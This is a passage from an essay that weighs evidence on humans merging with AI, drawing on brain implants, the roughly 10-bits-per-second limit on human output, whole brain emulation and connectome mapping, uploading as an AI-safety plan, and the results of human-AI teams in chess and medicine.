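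Neuralink wants VOICE to reach 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In the longer term, it also plans to offer implants to healthy people. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, describes a plan to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the device has proved consistently safe. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* gives 2030 as the target for the first implants in healthy people. Neuralink's past targets are a reason to doubt that date. In July 2024 Musk forecast a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, and the company has reached about 3 per cent of that number.

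### Merge Labs

Altman's company, Merge Labs, has much larger ambitions and much less to show so far. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes a statement in which Merge Labs promised to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue. The company thinks about this work "in decades rather than years".

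The founders explained the method in an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes detect only the neurons next to them, and today's implants reach only a few millimetres into the brain. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres, and co-founder Sumner Norman said it could still pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that wide holds dozens of neurons, so ultrasound alone gives a blurred picture. Merge Labs therefore wants to add proteins that attach to neurons and change with their activity in a way that ultrasound can detect.

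Existing ultrasound devices mostly track blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. Blood flow takes seconds to respond, whereas neurons fire in milliseconds, so tracking it would be a poor way to transmit fast thoughts. Some of the founders previously worked at a non-profit whose team used ultrasound to detect signals linked to hearing in people with brain injuries, which is an early step but still far from conversing with an AI.

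The founders did not say how they would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes that they would use gene therapy, and points out that no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of the technology isn't yet ready for use in a mainstream medical device. Another founder, Alex Blania, said that a lot of scientific risk remained and that the work would probably take many years.

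Merge Labs plans to start with patients, as its rivals did, and then move on to everyone else. Norman argues that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", because the technology that restores a lost function can later create a new one. This may be true of the hardware, but a decoder for a paralysed hand has an advantage over one for a new mental ability, because engineers know what a hand is supposed to do and the patient's brain already produces the commands for it.

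OpenAI also expects AI to interpret people's intentions from limited and noisy signals. The worse the signal, the more the AI would have to guess, as the language model does when it chooses between "car" and "cat". Such a system could seem very responsive to the person using it even if the AI made many of the choices.

### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for merger relies on a faster link between brain and computer, but the person using the link may be slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second. For example, a very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second.

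The rates for other skills are similar. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded inspects it for roughly 5.5 seconds beforehand, which works out at about 12 bits a second. The hands do nothing in those seconds, so hand speed can't explain the limit. Zheng and Meister estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times more. They predicted that an implant in Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

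The same arithmetic works for the implants, if we assume five characters to a word and one bit per character, and ignore errors.

| | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech decoding, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Very good typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's aim for speech | 140 | 11.7 |

Neuralink's cursor scores don't belong in the table because they are calculated as if every target were equally likely. A correct click on one of 1,024 squares counts as 10 bits, even if the next square was easy to guess.

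In 2025 the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the estimate leaves out most of the control of movement. Somebody who runs down a rocky path constantly adjusts dozens of muscles in response to what they see and feel, mostly without noticing. Zheng and Meister miss these adjustments because they count only the choices that matter to a task. An implant that captured all the adjustments would have a much higher data rate and would be very useful for controlling a robotic body, but it isn't obvious that it would bring anyone's reasoning closer to an AI's.

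Behaviour may also reveal only a small part of thought. A chess player who chooses among 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, but may have examined dozens of positions first. In principle, an implant could transmit those positions too. Zheng and Meister would reply that the player examines them one at a time, so the inner process is also slow. I think this is the more important disagreement for the merger view, and the trials can't settle it because their decoders detect attempted movements and speech rather than the reasoning behind them.

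Better hardware wouldn't settle the question either. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 bits a second for the company's Connexus implant, but that figure comes from benchmark tests in which a decoder identified the sounds sheep were hearing. The tests measured how much information the device can pick up, which may be far more than a person can deliberately send.

At 10 bits a second, sending a one-megabyte file (8 million bits) would take a little over nine days. Two computers connected by a gigabit link, which carries a billion bits a second, could transfer it in 8 milliseconds.

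The comparison is fair for raw data but misleading about meaning. If the file is plain English text, its million characters hold only a million bits of information, at one bit each. Our typist could produce it in about 28 hours. The other 7 million bits are there because computers usually store each character in eight bits, however predictable it is. A megabyte of random noise can't be shortened at all, even though it has no meaning.

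A very short message can also matter. Telling an AI to stop or continue may take only one bit, so a person might be able to direct a powerful AI through a slow link if they understood what it was doing well enough to know when to stop it.

### Sending signals in

Writing to the brain, which merger would also require, is harder than reading from it. A decoder can learn from a noisy sample of neurons, and its user can see when the cursor drifts and correct it. To write a particular thought, a device would have to produce a specific pattern of activity in specific neurons, and nobody knows that pattern for most thoughts. A stimulating electrode also activates many of the cells around it.

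The successes so far have involved the senses. In 2021 researchers at the University of Pittsburgh reported on a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. When they stimulated the touch area of his brain as the robotic hand gripped something, his median time on a set of tasks fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The signal helped even though it conveyed little more than that he was holding the object and how firmly.

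Science Corporation's PRIMA implant partly restores sight to people with age-related macular degeneration. It is approved in Europe and available in Germany, according to UA.News' *Medtech startup Science raises $400 million at a $3.5 billion valuation*. Its 378-pixel chip sits under the retina, and the patient's own optic nerve and visual cortex carry and process the signals. Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex directly. As of November 2026, no person had received it, and Clubic notes that Neuralink has published results only from monkeys.

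The trial closest to mental enhancement was a 2018 memory experiment. Researchers at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the University of Southern California worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, so that doctors could locate their seizures. The team recorded how neurons fired when a patient remembered a picture correctly, built a model of that activity, and used it to stimulate the same region during later trials. The patients' performance improved by about 35 per cent over their own baseline. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have partly repaired a deficit rather than enhanced normal memory. The experiment also tested memory for pictures, not reasoning.

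No trial has yet shown that an implant can raise a healthy person's reasoning above normal. The trials described here did not recruit healthy people or try to improve anyone's reasoning, so they don't rule this out. But they also provide no working example to support Kurzweil's forecast that brains will be connected to the cloud by the late 2030s. A proper test would compare healthy volunteers whose brains were connected to an AI with equally able people who used the same AI on a laptop. If both groups solved the same problems equally well, the implants would have shown no advantage over the laptops.

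## Attempts to copy a brain into a computer

Uploading would avoid the slow link between brain and computer, because the mind itself would run on the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described how somebody might do this, after a workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. They expected the first uploads to come from methods that destroy the brain, because scanning a living one in enough detail looks much harder. The procedure has six steps:

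1. **Preserve.** Chemicals fix the tissue in place, and a machine cuts it into extremely thin slices.
2. **Scan.** Electron microscopes photograph every slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the workshop settled on images with a resolution of 5 nanometres, from slices 50 nanometres thick.
3. **Trace.** Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. People correct its mistakes, such as a fibre that it has joined to the wrong cell.
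4. **Infer.** From the appearance of each cell and each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), software estimates how that part behaved in the living brain.
5. **Simulate.** A computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.
6. **Validate.** Researchers compare the model with the original. One test would be to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation still responds as the animal had learned to.

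Sandberg and Bostrom think people could copy a brain into a computer without a theory of intelligence if they had a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part affects its neighbours.

A model could also imitate a person without copying their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. The report calls this a simulation, which reproduces outward behaviour. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of the behaviour, so it would either have the memory or report that it had none.

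Uploading also requires deciding how much detail to copy. To emulate an old computer, a programmer copies what happens to its bits and can ignore the individual electrons. Turbulent water can't be simplified this way, because small eddies affect large ones. Uploading requires the brain to be more like the computer, with some level of detail below which nothing makes a difference to the mind. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that without such a level, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that it lies somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Nobody has settled the question since.

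### Why a wiring map is not enough

A connectome, the map produced by the tracing step, leaves a lot about the brain's behaviour undetermined, because circuits with the same map can differ in how strong their synapses are and whether those synapses raise or lower a neuron's voltage. Suppose neurons A and B each connect to neuron C through 10 synapses. If each synapse raises C's voltage by 0.1 millivolts, then A and B firing together raise it by 2 millivolts, which is probably too little to make C fire. If the synapses are ten times stronger, the voltage rises by 20 millivolts and C probably fires. If B's synapses lower the voltage instead of raising it, the two inputs cancel out.

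Electron microscope images contain little of the chemistry that would distinguish these cases. Neurons also send some signals outside the wiring by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which can act on cells the neuron has no synapse with. In 2023 a team stimulated neurons in a roundworm's head one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that differed from predictions based on the connectome.

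Recording the living brain would supply some of the missing information. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded at least 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time while distinguishing each neuron. In a mouse, scattered light limits optical recording to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. To emulate a mouse or human brain, researchers will therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom named this as one of the main uncertainties in 2008, and it was still unresolved in 2025.

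A model that matches recordings of neural activity may still have the wrong synapse strengths, since different combinations of strengths can produce the same activity. The errors might show up only in situations that the recordings didn't cover.

### From worm to mouse

This was the state of the work in late 2025:

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for several individuals | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
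| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Holding position in moving water |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Activity in the visual cortex during films |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Only tests of computing capacity, with simplified neurons |

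Researchers finished mapping the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing its neurons by hand on printed photographs. Forty years later, the worm is still the best reason to doubt that a map quickly leads to an emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its nervous system received no feedback from the senses. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, added that feedback. Its 136 neurons drive 96 simulated muscles, and the worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. The model has fewer than half of the real animal's neurons and reproduces one of its many behaviours, which also include learning which smells go with food.

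Other researchers ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 time steps ahead, at roughly 0.7 seconds per step. Their results imply that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Researchers would also have to choose which worm to copy, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Many of those differences may not matter, but nobody knows which.

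The fruit fly provides better news for uploading. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with over 50 million synapses, after software had done most of the tracing and people had spent 33 person-years correcting it. Philip Shiu and colleagues then turned the map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses the total, and fires if it reaches a threshold. When one neuron fires, its effect on another is:

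effect = sign × number of synapses × w

The sign is +1 if the neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took the signs from another group's predictions of each neuron's chemistry. The number of synapses comes from the map. The strength w is the same for every synapse and was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

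Of the model's 164 predictions that were tested by experiment, 91 per cent were correct, including which neurons a fly needs for feeding and for cleaning its antennae. This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and it shows that wiring can explain much of what happens in circuits that run fairly directly from a sense to a movement. But every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the chemistry that changes a brain's state. For instance, a hungry fly often prefers cooler places than a fed one, but the model doesn't represent hunger.

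Whether the model covers a whole brain depends on the definition. If the fly has 140,000 neurons, the model includes about 91 per cent of them. That meets the 90 per cent threshold in the 2025 report but not the 95 per cent threshold on the report's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Shiu co-wrote both and, according to a disclosure on the website, holds equity in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, so independent tests of his model would be especially useful.

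A film of a simulated fly walking would be weak evidence of an emulation. In 2025 another group trained an ordinary artificial neural network, without using a connectome, to make a detailed simulated body walk and fly by imitating real flies. Shiu's model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains about 33,000 more neurons. If somebody connected the model to a simulated body, another program would have to turn the brain's output into leg movements, and that program might produce most of what looks lifelike. Anyone who claims to have a running fly emulation should therefore show which movements depend on the copied wiring. They could do this by silencing the same neuron in the model and in living flies and comparing the results. A complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, also from 2025, should make it easier to build models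 that rely less on such added programs.

In mice, the largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium, which published it in 2025, recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was awake, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The cube contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly's brain, and 523 million synapses. The map and recordings are probably the best data so far for learning how a mammal's brain structure relates to its activity. But by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

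The most accurate models of this part of the brain don't use the map. A network trained on 900 minutes of recordings predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond to new films. By the diary standard this is a simulation, because it learned how the neurons respond without copying the mechanism that produces the responses. The Blue Brain Project took the opposite approach and built 4.2 million detailed neurons of rat cortex. It had no connectome to work from, so it connected neurons where their branches came close together and then removed connections until the densities looked right. An upload would have to copy a particular person, but this model resembles rat cortex in general and doesn't copy any particular rat.

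### What a human brain would take

A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but the volume that microscopes must scan is about 30 million times larger.

For the cost of scanning, the best starting point is a 2023 estimate for the mouse by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it would take 20 electron microscopes about five years to image a mouse's brain, at a cost of $200–300 million. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's and about 1,200 times as many neurons. If imaging costs rise with volume and correction costs with the number of neurons, then:

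imaging: 3,000 × $200–300 million = $600–900 billion

correction: 1,200 × $7–21 billion = about $8–25 trillion

To finish the imaging in five years would take 60,000 microscopes.

Nobody would pay these prices, but they have been falling. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. Newer AI software makes at least ten times fewer key tracing errors, which Zanichelli and colleagues say brings the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging. If that held for a whole human brain, the total would be between $1 trillion and $2 trillion. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron, nearly 10,000 times less than for the zebrafish.

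A cheaper kind of microscopy might help. It swells the tissue with a gel so that ordinary light can show details otherwise too small to see, and it can also label proteins that electron microscopes miss. One such system imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but far too coarsely to trace every neuron. Another version was sharp enough to trace neurons densely, but it covered only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

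The images would also require a lot of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, one cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points. At two bytes per point, images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 trillion gigabytes. In tests, compression has shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave about 16 billion gigabytes.

Running the finished model may be the easiest part. The website of Zanichelli and colleagues estimates that a human emulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The 2025 report mentions a leading AI chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding one emulation in memory would take between 3,500 and 10,400 of those chips. These figures are very uncertain. For a mouse, the report estimates about 10¹⁴ operations a second, while the website gives 50 to 100 times as many. Both also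 assume fairly simple neurons, and the requirements would be higher if the chemistry inside each cell matters.

Researchers still don't know how to infer from images of a brain how strong each synapse is and how it changes with experience. Until they do, even perfect images would not be enough to make a working emulation, however much money was spent on them.

### Uploading people before building AI

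Some people have nevertheless proposed uploading as a way to make AI safe. Koene favoured it over building safe AI from scratch, and people at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed a version of the plan. Researchers would upload a few trustworthy people before anyone built human-level AI. The uploads would then copy themselves, run faster than biological brains and work on AI safety. A hundred copies running at 100 times human speed would do 10,000 years of one person's research in a year. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, describes the hope that uploading could "scale trusted human cognition during a critical period."

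The plan would depend heavily on who the first uploads were and on whether copying preserved their aims. Feygin and colleagues add that the first upload should be a competent researcher, because only useful work could justify the risk.

The hundred fast copies would need 10,000 times as much computing as one upload running at normal speed, or about 10²³ operations a second on the website's estimate. Speeding up an upload may also be harder than copying it. A large brain model has to be spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange signals, and the connections between them are already one of the main bottlenecks. At 100 times human speed, each signal would have to arrive in a hundredth of the time. The first uploads might therefore think no faster than people, or even more slowly. The plan would then have to rely on running many copies, which helps only with work that can be divided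 up.

Critics fear that the plan would produce dangerous AI before any uploads. A faithful upload needs every part of a particular brain, including the memories and attachments that make the person trustworthy, but an AI developer might need only one general discovery, such as the rule by which the cortex strengthens some connections and weakens others. Such discoveries would probably come years before the first complete upload, and developers could use them to build a powerful brain-inspired AI that was not a copy of any person. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the fields that could use partial results. They counted this as a benefit, but it is a serious problem for a plan that relies on uploads coming first.

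Brain-inspired AI might be safer than other designs, but that could depend on which parts of the brain developers copy. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI built more like a brain would be easier to align with human values, and Sotala and Yampolskiy rank human-like designs among the most promising long-term approaches. But a developer in a hurry would copy whatever made the system more capable, and the resulting machine could learn the way the cortex does without any of the machinery that makes people care about each other.

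Supporters of uploading reply that their research adds little to AI progress. Most of it consists of slicing tissue, improving microscopes and tracing fibres, which doesn't show anyone how to build a mind. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that an emulation needs little understanding of how the whole brain works, a team could finish one without learning much that an AI developer could use. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people working directly on brain emulation by the 2025 report's estimate. AI has advanced enormously without a mammal's connectome, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI designs fundamentally different from brains. So far AI has probably helped brain mapping more than the reverse, since better software accounts for much of the fall in the cost of tracing.

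This reply is convincing for scanning but much less so for the inference step. An upload that couldn't form new memories would be useless as a researcher, so its makers would have to know how synapses change during learning, which is the kind of discovery the critics worry about. An AI developer is already involved in some of the relevant work, as Google Research is a partner in a Harvard-led project to map 10 cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampus. Supporters could reduce the risk by funding microscopes and tracing first and leaving the study of learning until later. But Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying structure, activity and chemistry together in small animals now, because otherwise nobody will know which details to scan in large ones.

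The supporters' reply also weakens their plan. If AI can advance without brain research, but brain mapping depends on better AI, then AI is likely to arrive before uploads. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is probably still a few decades away. An upload-first plan would therefore need somebody to hold back AI for most of that time, and uploads couldn't help because they wouldn't exist yet.

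## Experiments on humans and AI working together

People can keep up with AI by merging with it only if the human keeps contributing something. Nobody has tested this with a healthy brain wired to an AI, but people have worked with capable programs through a screen for almost thirty years, and the longest record comes from chess.

### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a chess program, or engine, during the games. The match ended 3–3. Chess players came to call a human–engine team a "centaur".

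In 2005 the Playchess server began hosting "freestyle" tournaments, which allowed any mixture of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that three of that year's four semifinalists were grandmasters with computers. The fourth, ZackS, was a team of two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, who used three ordinary computers and four chess engines. They won the final 2.5–1.5 against a Russian grandmaster working with a colleague rated above 2600.

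Some of the grandmasters in the event were about 1,000 rating points stronger than the amateurs. In the Elo system, a player whose opponent is rated D points higher can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For D = 1,000, that is about one point in 317 games. Skill at running the engines clearly mattered more than skill at chess. But both finalists had engines, so the final can't show that a centaur beats an engine alone. The results of the entrants that relied mainly on a computer are better evidence for that, because none of them, including the powerful Hydra machines, reached the last four.

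*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares freestyle teams with engines by the quality of their moves instead of their results. It uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines alone. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines' mistakes, so even in those years their advantage depended on the measure.

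By 2014 centaurs had only a small advantage over chess engines playing alone. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) gives the score after 18 of the 29 rounds of a tournament he directed. In 96 games against engines, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. That is 55.7 per cent of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 40 rating points. However, the centaurs had the white pieces, and moved first, in 54 of those games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so with an equal share of colours they would have scored about 54 per cent. Over 96 games, luck could easily produce a lead of that size. Against one private engine on powerful hardware, the centaurs had four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

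*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that a centaur, a human playing with a chess engine, won the tournament by a point. However, about five in six entrants were centaurs. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best centaur came third.

Nickel lists what the humans still did in 2014. They compared the engines' results when they differed, chose between moves the engines rated equally, and decided which lines deserved a longer look. They also made mistakes that an engine alone would not have made, such as entering the wrong move or running short of time. Players who consulted several engines still had to know which one to trust. One player, Erdogan Günes, had a winning attack, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw, and after three and a half minutes he settled for an even endgame. When Nickel tested the position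 later, one popular engine took 80 minutes to rank the winning move first, and another engine took three minutes.

### Chess with days to think

*Should The Future Be Human?* says that human help stopped improving chess engines' play about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, or around 2007. The freestyle results suggest that this happened later, probably between 2014 and 2017, though there were too few tournaments to date it precisely. In correspondence chess, where engines are legal and a game can last for years, it seems to have happened even later.

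CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, counted the draws in the first 32 world championship finals. The table adds the 33rd final from the official *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–68 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

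The 33rd final was more extreme than its percentage suggests, because its only ten wins all went to opponents of a former champion who died during the event. Those ten opponents shared the title. By August 2026 the players in the 34th final had completed 54 per cent of their games, all of them draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, insists that he did not win simply because he had the best computers. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he describes his new opening moves and long manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". In an earlier game, for example, the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to an endgame where the defender could block every advance. Edwards foresaw the blockade and chose a different endgame, which he won. The engines had not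 searched far enough ahead to tell the two endgames apart.

Edwards is gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), where he says that engines based on neural networks have since removed most of these chances. In one game of the final he had a four-step plan to lure a black pawn forward. The first two steps took more than forty moves. He thought he could force the third, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules. He tried something else and drew anyway. Over his 16 games in the final he had only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins was due to a clerical error.

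These finals contain no engines playing alone, so the draws are indirect evidence. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so a human could still be improving the moves without changing the result. But the draws show that even the best players can no longer turn whatever they add into wins. The players had days to consider each move, so the reason can't be human slowness, which was the bottleneck in the Amdahl calculation.

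The ten-year estimate was therefore too short, perhaps by half, but Alexander was right about the direction. People remained useful for roughly two decades after the best program passed the best human, and a defender of merger could fairly call that a long time. But it took that long partly because engines improved over decades on modest budgets, and general AI systems have been improving much faster.

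### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Most work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of chess. To study how humans and AI work together more widely, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, they kept the 74 that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. Those papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 results.

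A team that beats the unaided human has achieved what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. Human–AI synergy is harder to achieve, because the team must beat whichever of the two does better alone. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used a measure called Hedges' g. Leaving out a small correction, it is:

g = (team's average score − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

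The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If it is 10 points on a test, g = −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two did alone.

Human-AI teams performed worse than the stronger partner working alone, with an average synergy effect of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They performed better than the human alone, with an average effect of +0.64.

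The average conceals a split that matters a great deal for merger:

| Who did better alone | Average g for synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People who merge to avoid being left behind by a superior AI would be in the second row, where adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone.

One experiment in the collection comes close to isolating the cause. Its researchers kept the screen layout, the pool of participants and the AI's 73 per cent accuracy the same across different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The interface can't explain why people working with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone on birds but less accurate on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues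 suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

A rough calculation shows that even perfect teamwork would have gained little on the reviews. A person who guesses whether each review is fake will be right half the time, so to reach 55 per cent they need to know the answer in only a tenth of cases and guess the rest. Suppose they speak up only in that tenth and leave everything else to the AI, which is right 73 per cent of the time. If the AI is no better or worse on those cases than on others, the pair would be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.73, or about 76 per cent of cases. That is three points better than the AI alone, whereas the actual pairs did four points worse than the AI.

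Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results are now mostly out of date. Few of the systems were generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and about 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of answers. On tasks that involved creating something, the average was positive, at +0.19, but there were only 34 results and the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. That left open the possibility that chatbots would make better partners.

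So far, teams of people and generative AI have not done better, on average, than the teams in the earlier review. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated that review for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, teams again beat unaided people (g = 0.53). Where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, teams again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The intervals from the two reviews overlap, so this isn't good evidence that teamwork has got worse.

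The newer figure for synergy comes from just 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't test the AI alone. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the systems it covers were probably out of date by October 2026. The three researchers checked only samples of 30 papers for each stage of the work. A second AI agent checked the numbers extracted from another 30 papers and found no mistakes.

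Results varied enormously between experiments in both reviews, and some teams did achieve synergy. In the 2026 data, teams were more likely to do so when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because each partner can then do what it does best. It is weak support for the merger view, though, because partners who divide up the work behave more like colleagues than like one mind. The human's share is also safe only while people remain better at some part of the job.

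### Doctors with a chatbot

Medicine is a harder test than hotel reviews because the human partners are experts. In a randomized trial published in 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual reference sources, while the rest had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 awarded points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

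The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial found no clear benefit. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, and its median score was 92 per cent. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because there were so few cases.

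Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 could outscore them on its own. This may be partly because the researchers had written a careful prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the doctors asked it whatever they liked. Some probably used it as a search engine for particular facts instead of giving it the whole case. Others may have seen its answer and preferred their own.

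A second trial by much the same group, published in 2025, had a better result for the doctors. This time, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care, which often has no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were within a point of those of GPT-4 alone.

The loss was much larger for people without medical training. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what might be wrong in a described medical situation and where to seek help. Given the full description, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group relying on whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbot users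 often left out important symptoms and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

All three trials used written cases and models from 2023 or 2024. A doctor can examine a real patient and ask further questions, and a chatbot gets that information only if someone types it in. Newer models may ask better questions, which would help the public most. They would also score higher on their own, so a doctor working with one would have to do better to beat the model alone.

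### Poor teamwork or nothing to add

Defenders of merger can reply that a doctor who consults a chatbot has not merged with it, any more than two people passing notes have become one person. The Oxford participants failed largely because they had to put their symptoms into words and then interpret the answer. An AI with direct access to what they felt would have lost less information. On this view, the experiments measure how much is lost when people and AI communicate through a screen.

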